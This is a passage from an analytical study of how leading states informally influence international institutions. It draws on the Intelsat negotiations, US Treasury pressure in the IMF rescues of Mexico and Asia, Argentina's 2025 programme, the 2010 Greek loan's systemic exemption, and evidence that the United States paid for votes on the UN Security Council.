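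The early decisions mattered most to them, especially the choice of satellite. AT&T was developing medium-orbit satellites, which would probably have served mainly the profitable routes between rich countries. The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations, because it wanted to reach developing countries before they moved closer to the Soviet Union. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites and achieved global coverage in 1969, the year negotiations on the permanent terms began. The United States therefore got much of what it wanted before it gave up control. This resembles the exchange Stone describes at the IMF, except that the leading state took control in the early years instead of during occasional crises.

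The United States also had a weaker outside option than its technology suggests. It could launch satellites alone, but it needed ground stations in other countries and radio frequencies allocated by an international body with one vote per country. Imposing a system on other governments would also have undermined its effort to win their goodwill.

Some of what the United States gave up had stopped mattering to it, particularly since its armed forces had separate satellites for classified communications. But it also lost on a point it still cared about. American negotiators wanted to keep the ban on regional systems that might compete with Intelsat, but the 1973 agreements included a procedure for setting them up.

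The written promise to renegotiate probably helped the other members by giving them an occasion to use their growing bargaining power. But the United States kept its guaranteed majority for more than eight years, and the handover from COMSAT took until 1979.

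## The US Treasury and IMF rescue loans: Mexico 1995, Asia 1997–98

In each of the IMF's large rescues of the 1990s, a government was running out of the foreign currency it needed to pay its debts, and the Fund lent it far more than usual. The US Treasury took part at almost every stage, although American votes alone could not decide a loan. It is harder to tell whether the Treasury changed the Fund's decisions, because the Fund's managers often wanted the same thing and sometimes wanted it first.

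### Mexico: the Fund presses a reluctant borrower

Late on 19 December 1994, Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, was discussing the Middle East by telephone with Jeffrey Shafer, a US Treasury official, when Shafer mentioned that Mexico would devalue the peso the next day. Mexican officials had kept the Treasury informed of their plans, but nobody had told the Fund. Boughton's *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the IMF's own history based on confidential files and interviews with participants, describes the call.

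Over the next two weeks, IMF managers urged Mexico to borrow and Mexico refused. The country had just joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and its officials thought an IMF loan would be humiliating. Lawrence Summers, who ran international policy at the Treasury, believed Mexico had a temporary cash shortage that the United States could handle alone. Fischer suggested a loan on 26 December, without success. Two days later an IMF team arrived in Mexico City, on condition that it kept the visit secret and did not negotiate. On 4 January the Managing Director, Michel Camdessus, told the Mexican finance minister in what he later called "very strong language" to seek the Fund's help. Mexico asked for it on 6 January. By then Summers had also decided the IMF was needed.

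The Treasury was not the one pressing for a loan in December, as it would have been if Washington had simply been using the IMF to pay for a neighbour's rescue. Camdessus also promised Mexico generous treatment early on. On 11 January he flew there secretly and told President Ernesto Zedillo that he would try to lend well above the $2.5 billion then under discussion, an amount equal to Mexico's quota.

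IMF managers had their own reason for wanting a large loan. They feared contagion, in which investors frightened by Mexico would pull their money out of other developing countries too. Fischer worried about this from the first days of the crisis, when hardly anyone else at the Fund did. Most European directors on the Executive Board were sceptical, and the IMF's research staff expected only modest effects outside Argentina. The German director, Stefan Schoenberg, argued that if Argentina was in danger, the Fund should lend to Argentina. On 26 January, Camdessus nevertheless cleared a request for $7.8 billion, three times Mexico's quota.

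### From $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion

The IMF loan was supposed to supplement a US government guarantee for $40 billion of private loans to Mexico, but Congress had to approve the guarantee. On the evening of 30 January, the Speaker of the House of Representatives told the White House that the proposal would certainly be defeated. Around midnight, President Clinton agreed to lend Mexico $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury could use without asking Congress. This halved the American contribution hours before the New York markets opened.

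| Time in Washington | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 1:00 a.m. | Summers tells Fischer that the guarantees are dead |
| About 6:00 a.m. | Fischer tells Camdessus |
| 7:00 a.m. | Camdessus tells the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, that he will ask the board for $17.8 billion |
| 9:00 a.m. | The Executive Board hears of the plan |
| 11:15 a.m. | Clinton and the IMF announce it |
| 1 February, midday | Directors receive the revised staff paper |
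| 11:30 p.m. | The board meeting ends with the loan approved |

According to Boughton, Camdessus came up with the increase without consulting anyone in the American government. Rubin asked in disbelief whether he could deliver so much, and Camdessus replied that the board would have to agree if it wanted to keep him. That day, however, Rubin told reporters that the IMF had raised its share thanks to Summers's work the night before. Boughton's official history has some reason to portray the Fund as independent, but Rubin's memoir also describes Camdessus's offer as unusually daring, which would be odd if the Treasury had arranged it.

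Directors usually have three weeks to study a loan proposal and consult their governments. For the Mexican loan, the meeting ended about 38 hours after they first heard of the larger sum, and they had the revised paper for less than 12 hours. Seven European directors, with about 32% of the votes, appeared to oppose the loan, but no director voted against it. Five of the seven European offices had their abstentions recorded: Schoenberg for Germany, Huw Evans for the United Kingdom, Jarle Bergo for Norway, and Oleh Havrylyshyn and Krzysztof Link, the deputies of the Dutch and Swiss directors. The French representative expressed strong reservations but had instructions not to object formally. The Belgian representative asked to abstain, then withdrew the request on orders from his finance minister.

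The loan needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so seven votes against would not have stopped it. During the meeting, however, some participants wondered whether such exceptional financing required 70% of all votes. Under that rule, the seven could have blocked it.

The Europeans thought the package too large and feared that rescuing Mexico's creditors would encourage reckless lending. They also believed that Camdessus and the Americans had settled the matter between themselves. German officials were angry with Summers too, because his G-7 colleagues had understood him to promise that he would consult them before choosing an alternative to the guarantees. Boughton thinks the protest was mainly about procedure. The G-7 finance ministers' unanimous endorsement of the loan on 4 February supports this view.

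The larger loan therefore comes close to an American override but does not clearly meet the test for one. The United States wanted it and several important members had serious objections, but a majority was willing to approve it. That majority is weaker evidence against an override than it seems, because Camdessus had already announced the figure and rejecting it could have caused the collapse that everyone feared. Even so, Camdessus was the one who rushed the board, although the Treasury had left a gap in the package that he felt he had to fill.

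### Rubin's threat

The Treasury put much more direct pressure on the Fund three weeks later. The board had approved $7.8 billion for immediate payment and up to $10 billion more after a review. Camdessus hoped that other countries' central banks would provide most of the second sum, with the IMF covering any shortfall. Rubin thought the IMF had committed to lending all of it.

On 21 February, hours before American and Mexican officials were due to sign their own loan agreement, Rubin threatened to cancel it unless Camdessus promised the full $17.8 billion. He then made the disagreement public at the signing ceremony. Camdessus gave the board three options, including withdrawing the extra money and calling Rubin's bluff. After two meetings the directors let their original decision stand, although Camdessus kept looking for other lenders until April.

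Rubin's threat to withdraw the American loan is a clear case of a leading state using an outside option to influence the IMF. Mexico's rescue depended on the loan, and the Fund would have faced a disaster without it. But the threat mostly held the board to a decision it had already made, so it is weaker evidence that the United States could get the board to make a new one.

In early June, Summers and Camdessus agreed over lunch how much the Treasury and the IMF would each pay out that summer. When IMF staff proposed a schedule for the whole $10 billion, eight European directors asked them to leave the payments after August unspecified. The other directors did not support this, but the board encouraged Mexico to borrow no more than it had to. Mexico borrowed $12.9 billion from the Fund in 1995 and had repaid everything by August 2000, well ahead of schedule.

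### Thailand: American influence without American money

Congress responded to the Mexican rescue by restricting the Treasury's use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund until the end of September 1997. The Thai baht collapsed in July 1997, before the restriction expired. President Clinton could have lifted the restriction by certifying that the crisis threatened vital American interests, but he chose not to. The United States therefore made no loan of its own to Thailand, while Japan offered $4 billion, as much as the IMF.

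The Treasury still had a large influence on the terms. Thailand's central bank had committed most of its foreign currency to future transactions. Thai officials were determined to keep this secret, and almost all IMF staff and managers feared that publishing the figures would cause panic. Summers argued that the markets already had a fair idea of the problem and implied that American support for the IMF loan depended on publication. Fischer reluctantly agreed, and the Fund made publication a condition of the loan.

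Of all the decisions in these rescues, the requirement to publish the figures comes closest to passing the test. The United States wanted it, although the borrower and the Fund's own staff did not, and the negotiators would almost certainly have left it out if Summers had not insisted. But there is no evidence that other creditor governments objected, and the board approved the loan without dissent. The figures, published on 21 August, showed commitments of $23.4 billion, more than the whole rescue package of about $17 billion, and the baht kept falling. However, Summers may have been right that the figures would have come out anyway.

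American officials also settled an argument among IMF staff over whether Thailand should guarantee bank deposits, siding with those who favoured a guarantee. Influencing the decision was easier because the staff were divided.

### Korea: two sets of negotiators

South Korea tried to avoid the IMF by asking Japan for help, but Japan would not lend without an IMF programme. Korea announced on 21 November 1997 that it would ask the IMF for a loan. When the IMF's negotiators arrived five days later, they found that the central bank could use at most $9 billion of its $24 billion in reserves. Foreign debt of $15 billion was due before the end of December.

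On 27 November Clinton telephoned the Korean president to urge reforms, and Rubin sent a Treasury official, David Lipton, to Seoul. Lipton had once worked for Hubert Neiss, the head of the IMF team. He stayed at the team's hotel for several days, meeting Neiss and, separately, Korean officials. Neiss had to find terms that Korea would carry out and the United States would support.

The Treasury wanted Korea to reform its financial system and open it further to foreign capital, partly because it believed in these reforms and partly because American competitors of Korean companies were lobbying for them. The programme matched these aims in several respects. For example, Korea committed to letting foreign financial institutions buy Korean banks.

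But the IMF had been recommending that Korea open its financial markets since the early 1990s, and the OECD had required some of the same changes when Korea joined. IMF staff in Washington also wanted a tough programme. Several department heads rejected a draft from Neiss that proposed a small rise in interest rates and modest reforms. The Fund's chief economist, Michael Mussa, called the draft "a massive and unjustified bailout without adequate conditionality". Directors from the other large creditor countries apparently agreed that their support would depend on stronger terms. American pressure may well have affected individual conditions, but the demand for a stricter programme does not pass the test, because other leading members shared it.

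### Why the first Korean package failed

On 4 December 1997 the IMF's board approved a loan to Korea of $21 billion, more than 19 times the country's quota. With promises from the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and a group of rich countries, the announced total reached $55 billion. Korea could draw only $5.6 billion immediately. The rich countries had promised $20 billion as a "second line of defense", but for two weeks they would not say when or whether they would pay it.

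The plan depended on foreign banks renewing the short-term loans they had made to Korean banks. They were renewing about 30% of the loans that fell due. The IMF team assumed that the announcement would raise this to 90%, although it knew that was unrealistic. A newspaper then published the Fund's confidential report on Korea's weaknesses, and two presidential candidates promised to renegotiate the terms. The central bank also kept a 25% ceiling on short-term interest rates, which was too low to persuade investors to hold the Korean won. The currency lost 45% of its value against the dollar in two weeks. By 23 December the renewal rate had fallen to 15%, and Korea was about a week from default.

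The obvious alternative was a standstill, in which the foreign banks would agree to stop demanding repayment. Germany's director had argued in November that the banks should bear a fair share of the cost, and on 11 December the Japanese director and some Europeans supported asking them to maintain their loans. IMF staff drew up a plan for Korea to impose a standstill itself if it had to. Rubin and Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, opposed a standstill because they thought it would make banks less willing to lend to other developing countries.

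The American position changed within days of Korea's presidential election on 18 December. The day after the vote, a Korean envoy, Kihwan Kim, offered Summers what he called "IMF-plus". If the United States would help persuade the banks to renew their loans, Korea would go beyond the IMF's conditions, perhaps by making it easier for firms to dismiss workers and giving foreign companies more access to Korean markets. Lipton returned to Seoul and met the president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, on 22 December. Rubin then began asking the other large creditor governments to help with the banks.

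On 23 December, senior G-7 finance officials agreed on a plan by telephone. Each finance ministry would ask its country's banks to renew their loans to Korea, central banks would coordinate the renewals, and the IMF would help Korea track them bank by bank. To encourage the banks, governments promised to pay out $8 billion of the second line by early January, and the IMF brought forward a $2 billion payment. Officials telephoned bankers at home over Christmas. By late January banks were renewing nearly 80% of the loans, and on 28 January they agreed to convert $24 billion of short-term debt into longer-term loans guaranteed by the Korean government.

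American opposition had helped keep the standstill out of consideration for most of December, and the plan came together quickly once the Treasury changed its mind. The delay hurt Korea, which was using up its reserves to repay foreign banks. But most of the IMF's senior staff and directors had also opposed a standstill, so the United States was not overriding the Fund. The envoy's offer to Summers is better evidence of informal power. Korea was in the middle of an IMF programme, yet it was offering additional reforms to one member of the Fund because that member could do something for it that the Fund could not.

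### Indonesia: limits of pressure on a borrower

Indonesia agreed on its first programme, with $10 billion from the IMF, at the end of October 1997. Summers had helped the negotiations along with a telephone call to the finance minister that seemed to promise American backup money. The programme closed 16 insolvent banks but insured only small deposits. Frightened savers withdrew their money from other banks.

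The second agreement, which President Suharto signed on 15 January 1998, contained a long list of reforms. Indonesia was to break up monopolies, including the marketing boards for cloves and vanilla, and cancel its national car project. Many of these measures threatened businesses owned by Suharto's family and friends. They also suited the United States, whose director at the IMF, Karin Lissakers, later demanded evidence that Indonesia was breaking up the monopolies and opening the markets to foreign investors. However, reformers inside the Indonesian government had proposed many of the changes, and World Bank staff in Jakarta had drafted much of the list.

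Other members objected more strongly than they had in Korea's case. The Japanese government disagreed with closing the banks and dismantling the monopolies, but still supported the Fund's role. Australia's foreign minister warned that the programme would "tear apart the social fabric" of Indonesia. He, the treasurer and the central bank governor all travelled to Washington to ask for gentler terms and more support for Suharto, but neither the Treasury nor Camdessus gave way.

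IMF managers also failed to win more American support for Indonesia. In February, Fischer and Neiss privately urged the US government to lead a stronger financial and political effort, but it refused, as Treasury officials were coming to believe that the economy would not recover until Suharto left office. The IMF held back a $3 billion payment planned for March. That decision does not pass the test for dominance, because Suharto was not carrying out the programme and the IMF had good reason under its ordinary rules to withhold the money.

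The United States also could not make Suharto carry out what he had signed. Clinton called him repeatedly and sent Summers and a former vice president to see him. Suharto told his aides that they did not need to implement the programme fully and compared his signature to the tactics of a guerrilla war. A revised agreement in April contained 114 commitments on structural reform. The board approved a payment of almost $1 billion on 4 May with no abstentions, although directors from developing countries complained that the Fund was micromanaging Indonesia. Suharto announced an increase in fuel prices early, riots followed, and he resigned on 21 May.

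The United States used the IMF more clearly for political ends in September 1999, during violence over independence in East Timor, which Indonesia then controlled. Clinton told an Indonesian minister that talks with the Fund could not resume until the crisis was resolved, and the IMF suspended its support. This condition did not come from Indonesia's economic programme, so the United States was using the IMF for a purpose outside its normal work. But other governments were also pressing for the suspension, so the case does not show that the United States overrode the other members.

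### The Asian Monetary Fund

The rescue of Thailand had shown that Asian governments could raise a lot of money without the United States. In September 1997, Japan proposed to make this permanent with an Asian Monetary Fund of about $100 billion, which would lend to countries in the region during a crisis. The United States would not have been a member.

Rubin and Summers campaigned against the idea, arguing that it would duplicate the IMF and let governments avoid difficult reforms by borrowing on easier terms. The IMF's managers also opposed it, and China, wary of Japanese leadership in the region, did not support it. Japan could not get agreement at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Hong Kong that month. In November, finance officials from Asia and the United States met in Manila and settled for regular regional consultations, with the IMF still in the central role.

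The defeat of Japan's proposal for a large regional fund cannot count as an override, because no IMF decision was involved. But the fund would have given Korea and Indonesia somewhere else to borrow, making the IMF's conditions easier to refuse. By helping to stop it, the United States protected the IMF's position and its own influence over future IMF loans. The proposal would have been much harder to defeat if China had supported Japan.

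The United States could not prevent Japan from lending its own money. Malaysia did not borrow from the IMF during the crisis, and in September 1998 it restricted the flow of money out of the country, against the Fund's general advice. *Boats Against the Current*, another chapter of the IMF's history, recounts that Japan announced a regional loan programme in October, timed to help Malaysia when few others would. Malaysia recovered about as strongly as its neighbours, and in July 1999 most IMF directors acknowledged that the Fund had overreacted to the restrictions. Malaysia's success shows how much freedom a government had if it did not need the IMF's money, but it does not prove that Korea could have done the same, because Malaysia had started with less short-term foreign debt.

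### Argentina since 2025

Argentina is a recent test of whether the pattern persists. In April 2025 the IMF approved a $20 billion programme for President Javier Milei's government, although the country was already the Fund's largest debtor. When the peso came under pressure that autumn, the US Treasury offered a $20 billion currency swap, which let Argentina exchange pesos for dollars, and bought pesos itself. It did so shortly before midterm elections in which President Trump openly supported Milei.

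Stone's theory predicts that the IMF would treat Argentina leniently, because the country badly needed the money and its government was a close ally of Washington. The target for Argentina's 2026 budget surplus before interest payments did fall, from 2.2% of national output to 1.4% (Morales 2026, *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*). But the IMF often relaxes targets when circumstances change, so the lower target is weak evidence of American pressure. In early 1998, for example, the IMF let Thailand replace a planned surplus of 1% of output with a deficit of 2% because the recession was worse than expected.

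Argentina has also met some of the Fund's main demands. By June 2026 it had made all its payments to the IMF, according to IANS's *IMF: Argentina Making Important Economic Progress* (2026). 24EcoNews' *IMF approves Argentina disbursement as political doubts eclipse macro gains* (2026) reports that the central bank has bought nearly $16 billion in foreign currency so far in 2026. In late October, IMF staff and the government agreed on the programme's third review. The agreement would release about $900 million if the board approves it in a vote expected in early December, according to The Rio Times' *IMF and Argentina Agree on Four Measures* (2026).

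In Mexico's rescue in 1995, the American contribution shrank and the IMF increased its own. The order was different in Argentina in 2025, when the IMF had already lent when the Treasury added its support. If the Treasury could obtain whatever it wanted from the Fund, it would have had less need to risk American money. But the Treasury's swap also made Argentina less likely to default on the IMF, which helped protect the Fund from the consequences of a very large loan to one borrower.

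Argentina's programme fits the pattern of exceptional loans to countries that matter to Washington, but there is not yet enough evidence to call any part of it an override. Most of the evidence about who proposed the larger loan to Mexico and who resisted it came from board minutes, internal memoranda and later interviews, and historians do not yet have comparable records for Argentina.

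## European governments and the IMF loan to Greece in 2010

Between 1995 and 2002 the IMF made eleven very large loans under a clause about "exceptional circumstances", a term it had deliberately left undefined. In 2002 the Executive Board adopted written conditions for such loans. In May 2010 the Board changed one of these conditions in the same decision that approved a loan to Greece. Investigators later saw many of the internal papers, so it is possible to trace how this change came about.

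### The conditions before May 2010

A member could normally borrow up to 200% of its quota in a year and 600% in total. To borrow more, it had to meet four conditions, which Schadler (2016), in *Living with Rules*, a background study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, sets out:

1. The country faces exceptional pressure on its foreign payments and needs more than the normal limits allow.
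2. A "rigorous and systematic analysis" indicates a high probability that its public debt is sustainable in the medium term.
3. It has prospects of borrowing from private investors again while it still owes money to the Fund.
4. Its programme has a reasonably strong prospect of success, given the government's political and institutional capacity to carry it out.

Debt is sustainable, roughly, if a government can keep paying it without owing more and more relative to national output. A country that failed the second condition could still get a large loan if it first agreed to restructure its debt, meaning its creditors would accept less money or later payment.

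The conditions were partly a defence against powerful members. IMF staff warned in 2002 that too much discretion left the Fund open to pressure to lend when the prospects were poor. When the board considered whether the risk of a crisis spreading to other countries should help justify a loan, many directors objected that this would favour large members. They agreed that the Fund could lend above its limits in such cases, but only if the country met the other conditions.

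### Why Greece did not clearly qualify

In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government disclosed that its budget deficit for the year would exceed 12.5% of national output, more than triple earlier estimates. The government owed over €300 billion, and €8.5 billion of that was due on 19 May 2010. Because Greece used the euro, it could not devalue its currency to help its exporters.

The proposed programme combined loans with spending cuts and tax rises worth 11% of output. IMF staff projected that Greece's debt would peak at about 150% of output, and that private investors would start lending to the country again by mid-2012. According to Schadler, the second projection was based only on the first. Both assumed that the government would do everything it had promised. The staff also tested worse outcomes, but only mild ones, such as growth one percentage point lower each year. They had expected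 the economy to be 5.5% smaller in 2012 than in 2009, but it was 17.8% smaller. Schadler finds their reasoning weak even given what they knew at the time, but does not fault them for the forecasting error itself, since large errors are common in IMF programmes.

Senior staff disagreed about whether Greece met the second condition, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Two Key IMF Decisions*. Some believed Greece could manage without a restructuring. Others thought its debt failed the test and an orderly restructuring was feasible. A third group agreed about the debt but considered a restructuring too risky, or impossible to arrange before the May payment.

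The department that checks loans against the Fund's policies would not certify that Greece qualified, and the loan document needed its signature. According to Blustein's *Laid Low* (2015), a journalist's account based on interviews and unpublished documents, the Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, would not force anyone to sign but was determined that the loan should go ahead. He settled the argument with a compromise. Staff would tell the board that Greece's debt was sustainable "on balance", and the Fund would stop requiring a high probability of sustainability if there was a high risk of the crisis spreading internationally. This waiver became known as the systemic exemption.

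### A rule change inside a loan decision

The staff put the exemption into a few sentences of a 136-page report on the Greek loan. Directors received the report on 5 and 6 May for a meeting on Sunday 9 May, instead of the usual two weeks ahead. In mid-April, staff had told them that Greece could meet all four conditions if it carried out a strong programme.

The haste was only partly due to the emergency. De Las Casas (2016), in *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis*, found that IMF management had been considering ways to change the condition since at least the end of April without telling the board. At an internal meeting, some participants worried that changing it openly would damage confidence in the programme. Staff noted that they could make the change quietly by including it in the loan report.

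The Swiss director, René Weber, noticed the passage while reading the report on a flight to Washington. He raised it at the meeting, where some directors asked for an exception limited to Greece and others for a separate discussion. The Fund's chief lawyer replied that the board had no authority to exempt a single country. Approving the loan also meant approving the new rule, so directors could not vote for the loan alone. Nobody voted against the decision or abstained, though one director later said he had felt "cornered". Others told Blustein that they had understood the change before the meeting.

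The IMF loan was for €30 billion, or about 32 times Greece's quota (3,212%), according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016). The previous record relative to quota was Korea's 1997 loan, at just over 19 times. Mexico's 1995 loan had been about seven times its quota. Euro area governments promised Greece another €80 billion.

### What directors objected to

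Most of the criticism on 9 May came from outside the euro area. Equipo Nizkor's *Minutes of the IMF board meeting on the Greek Bailout* (2010) reproduces a confidential memorandum, dated the next day, that lists who complained about what:

| Objection | Directors who raised it |
|---|---|
| The growth forecasts were too optimistic | China, Switzerland |
| The programme was extremely risky | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Russia |
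| It should have included a debt restructuring | Argentina, Brazil, India, Russia, Switzerland |
| Staff had changed the second condition "silently" | Switzerland, supported by Australia, Brazil and Iran |

Brazil's director, Paulo Nogueira Batista, said the programme might be seen as "a bailout of Greece's private debt holders, mainly European financial institutions". Argentina's director thought it repeated the mistakes that had preceded his country's default in 2001. Russia's director was less pessimistic than some, pointing out that earlier programmes in Brazil and Turkey had succeeded even though they had also looked very risky.

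Staff answered that the Greek government had itself ruled out a restructuring, and that one would be hard to organise because so many different investors held the bonds. John Lipsky, who chaired the meeting, told the doubters, "There is no Plan B." According to Reuters' *Technocrats in crisis* (2015), the board minutes show that nearly half the directors thought the programme would not work, but they voted for it anyway. Nogueira Batista warned that Brazil might not support the programme in future, and later refused to back further lending to Greece, as VOA reported.

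### The Evaluation Office's findings

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2016 that the Fund had followed its procedures for very large loans only perfunctorily. The board met informally eight times before 9 May, but management did not tell directors how much the IMF would lend until 2 May. By then the euro area's finance ministers were already endorsing the package. De Las Casas points out that European directors could get information from their own governments, while most others learned more from the press than from IMF staff.

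The Office distinguished the exemption from the decision not to restructure, and found that the exemption was an internal IMF matter that the Europeans had not requested. Schadler adds that many of the government officials interviewed were not fully aware of the four conditions. But European policymakers had already decided against a restructuring before they invited the IMF in late March to take part, and Strauss-Kahn went along with them. The Fund needed the exemption to lend on those terms, so European governments could cause a change in its rules without asking for it or fully knowing the rules.

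The Office did not claim that a proper debate would have led to a different decision. Directors who spoke to its investigators thought that earlier consultation would have had little or no effect on the result. The Office recommended procedures to limit political intervention in the Fund's technical analysis, but many directors noted that political considerations could help make a programme feasible, according to the IMF's *Chairman's Summing Up*.

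### Who gained from the delay

The timing of a restructuring can affect which creditors bear the losses. Suppose a government owes private investors 300 and can afford to repay only 200. If it restructures immediately, every investor loses a third. Suppose instead that official lenders first provide 100, and the government uses it to repay bonds as they fall due. It still owes 300, but the investors who held those bonds have lost nothing. If the official lenders insist on full repayment, the investors who hold the remaining 200 in bonds lose 100, half their money.

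Investors whose Greek bonds matured in 2010, 2011 or early 2012 were paid in full, while the remaining private investors lost more than half the value of about €200 billion in bonds in 2012. According to Blustein, French banks initially had about €60 billion at stake in Greece and German banks had €35 billion. At the IMF board meeting, the Dutch, French and German directors passed on promises that their banks would broadly maintain their lending to Greece. But ThePressProject's *IMF leak European banks had committed to maintain exposure in Greek bonds*, citing the newspaper *El País*, reports that these banks had halved their holdings of Greek government bonds by the beginning of 2012. Taxpayers in the lending countries took on much of the risk that the banks had escaped.

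Greece avoided an immediate default, which would also have been very painful. Whether it would have done better with an early debt restructuring is still disputed. The IMF's own review, *Greece* (2013), criticised the programme for undue delays in restructuring. Olli Rehn, then the European Union's economics commissioner, replied that he could not remember Strauss-Kahn proposing one. Christine Lagarde, who had opposed a restructuring as French finance minister and later succeeded Strauss-Kahn, argued that the loan had bought time to build defences for other countries and had kept Greece in the euro. She called the IMF's role in the euro area programmes a "qualified success", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF rebuked over role in Troika and its lending to Greece, Ireland* (2016).

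### Votes, money and fear of contagion

Euro area governments had about a third of the IMF's votes, too few to approve or block a loan, so their votes alone cannot explain the decision. They needed the support of other large members, and the Evaluation Office found that members with a majority of the votes preferred not to restructure Greece's debt at the start.

Strauss-Kahn was a European, as heads of the IMF have been by custom, and a possible candidate for the French presidency. Blustein acknowledges the conflict of interest but found no convincing evidence that it affected Strauss-Kahn's decisions. There is better evidence that he wanted to keep the Fund relevant after several years in which few countries had needed it. He told Blustein that exclusion from the euro area would have been "lethal" to the IMF. To get the Fund included, he offered the European Commission the lead. A managing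 director from outside Europe might have made the same offer.

The euro area probably influenced the IMF more through its money than through its votes. European governments were to provide €8 for every €3 from the IMF, and Greece had to accept their refusal to restructure its debt as a condition of receiving their loans. IMF negotiators worked with the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) in a group known as the troika, and had to agree on a common position with them before talking to the Greek government. The Fund could have offered a smaller loan, or only advice, but it could not have replaced the Europeans' €80 billion. The Europeans could also have rescued Greece without the IMF, as several of their leaders would have preferred.

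The ECB also had leverage. Greek banks needed its emergency loans to survive, and they pledged Greek government bonds as security. The ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, maintained that these loans would stop if the bonds were in default.

American support made it easier to find a majority. President Obama and his Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, spent hours on the phone that weekend urging European leaders to create a large fund to protect other countries, because American banks had $3.6 trillion at stake in European banks. But Schadler found no evidence that any government took a direct part in rewriting the IMF's condition.

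Many of those involved also sincerely feared that restructuring Greece's debt would endanger other euro countries. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed less than two years earlier, and the IMF's European Department had opposed a restructuring in March because of this danger. The analysis behind the fear was thin. One internal study considered a default on 80% of Greece's foreign debts in which creditors recovered nothing, which is far more severe than a negotiated restructuring. Schadler found no written comparison with the opposite risk, that lending more to a country that might be insolvent would also frighten investors. Some of those who warned of contagion had banks to protect, and Schadler considers it impossible to separate analysis from self-interest in the European position.

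### How the exemption ended

Several directors had asked the board to revisit the exemption soon, but it did not do so for three years. Meanwhile, the Fund used the exemption for Ireland and Portugal. Schadler finds it puzzling that the Fund also used it for a second Greek loan in March 2012, after private creditors had agreed to a restructuring.

IMF staff proposed abolishing the exemption in 2014. According to Reuters, the US government still wanted to keep it in 2015. But Congress used the quota reform to press for stricter lending rules, and the board removed the exemption in January 2016. The staff argued that postponing action on a country's debt hurts its chances of recovery, encourages reckless lending and may not prevent contagion, because investors still worry about the debt.

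The 2016 text kept some of the Fund's flexibility instead of restoring the old rule. A country whose debt is sustainable, but not with a high probability, can still get a very large loan if money from other sources makes the debt more sustainable and gives the Fund enough extra protection. That money can come from a restructuring, and it does not have to make the debt sustainable with a high probability. However, the danger of contagion alone no longer justifies a loan.

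### One state or a bloc

Germany was the strongest member of the euro area, and no large European loan was possible without it. Chancellor Angela Merkel used this position to bring in the IMF, overruling Trichet and President Sarkozy of France. She believed that German voters would accept a loan only if a credible outsider enforced strict terms.

But Germany did not dictate the decision on restructuring. In the spring of 2010, senior IMF staff secretly met French and German finance officials at a Washington hotel to argue that Greece would probably need to restructure its debt before long. The Germans were fairly receptive, but the French were not. Trichet was the firmest opponent, though the European Central Bank, which he led, is not an IMF member and has no votes there. Every euro area government also had to approve the European loans, so a reluctant government had more influence than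 its size would suggest.

This was therefore influence by a bloc, and it only partly meets the test for an override. The condition in force on 8 May 2010 would have ruled out the loan, and several members objected to the loan's terms. But a majority was entitled to change the condition and was willing to lend. That majority is less convincing because the change was secret, and directors had two days to consider it and could not reject it without rejecting the rescue.

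The bloc's influence also had limits. In 2015 the IMF refused to join a third Greek rescue unless European governments offered substantial debt relief, and it published an analysis that contradicted their position. By then Greece owed most of its debt to euro area governments, so the Fund was asking its influential members to take the loss.

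## Statistical tests of favouritism in IMF and World Bank lending

Journalists and historians were drawn to the IMF's rescues of Mexico, Korea and Greece partly because powerful governments were so visibly involved. Such cases can show how influence works but not how common it is, since few people write about routine loans to countries that the United States ignores. Examples for and against favouritism are also easy to find. Gabon, independent since 1960, first sat on the Security Council and first borrowed from the IMF in 1978. Oil-rich Trinidad and Tobago sat on the Council in 1985 and 1986 and received no loan. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2008) gives both examples. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked the IMF about some of their cases, a spokesman called the evidence "anecdotal and circumstantial".

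Researchers have therefore compared lending across many countries and decades. American allies may differ from other countries in ways that matter to any lender, such as how well they manage their budgets, so finding that they get more money would not by itself show favouritism. A better test needs something that makes a country more useful to the United States without changing its economy, and a temporary seat on the UN Security Council comes close.

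### The rotating-seat test

Each of the UN Security Council's ten elected members serves for two years and cannot stand again immediately, so its vote is valuable only for a known period. If its aid rises when it joins and falls when it leaves, another government may well be paying for the vote.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes, so a single elected member rarely decides the outcome. By the Shapley-Shubik index, each elected member has less than 0.2% of the voting power and each permanent member has 19.6%. The United States might still pay for an elected member's vote because it also values unanimity. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, cite research in which unanimous resolutions raised American public support for using force by six to ten percentage points.

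The United States has also punished members for their votes. When Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in 1990, US secretary of state James Baker passed its ambassador a note calling this "the most expensive vote you have ever cast", and the United States cut all $70 million of its aid to the country.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tested whether the United States systematically paid for votes. They considered two other reasons aid might rise: a seat could draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country's growing activity in world affairs could win it both the seat and more aid. Their data covered American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, with 5,425 country-year observations. They compared each country with itself in other years and allowed for worldwide and regional trends.

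A country received 59% more American aid while it sat on the UN Security Council. For a country that received the sample average, about $26 million a year in 1996 prices, that would be roughly $16 million more. The estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce one at least this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time.

The timing of the extra aid is stronger evidence of favouritism than its average size. Kuziemko and Werker divided the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Council members received no extra aid in the years with the fewest articles and nearly 170% more in the years with the most. Governments campaign for seats years ahead, so they cannot arrange to serve during a crisis. Controlling for income per person reduces the 170% figure to about 110%, but it also shrinks the sample by over a quarter.

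Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, roughly doubled by the second year of the term, and then fell back close to its old level. If aid had risen because donors became aware of the country's needs, it should have stayed high.

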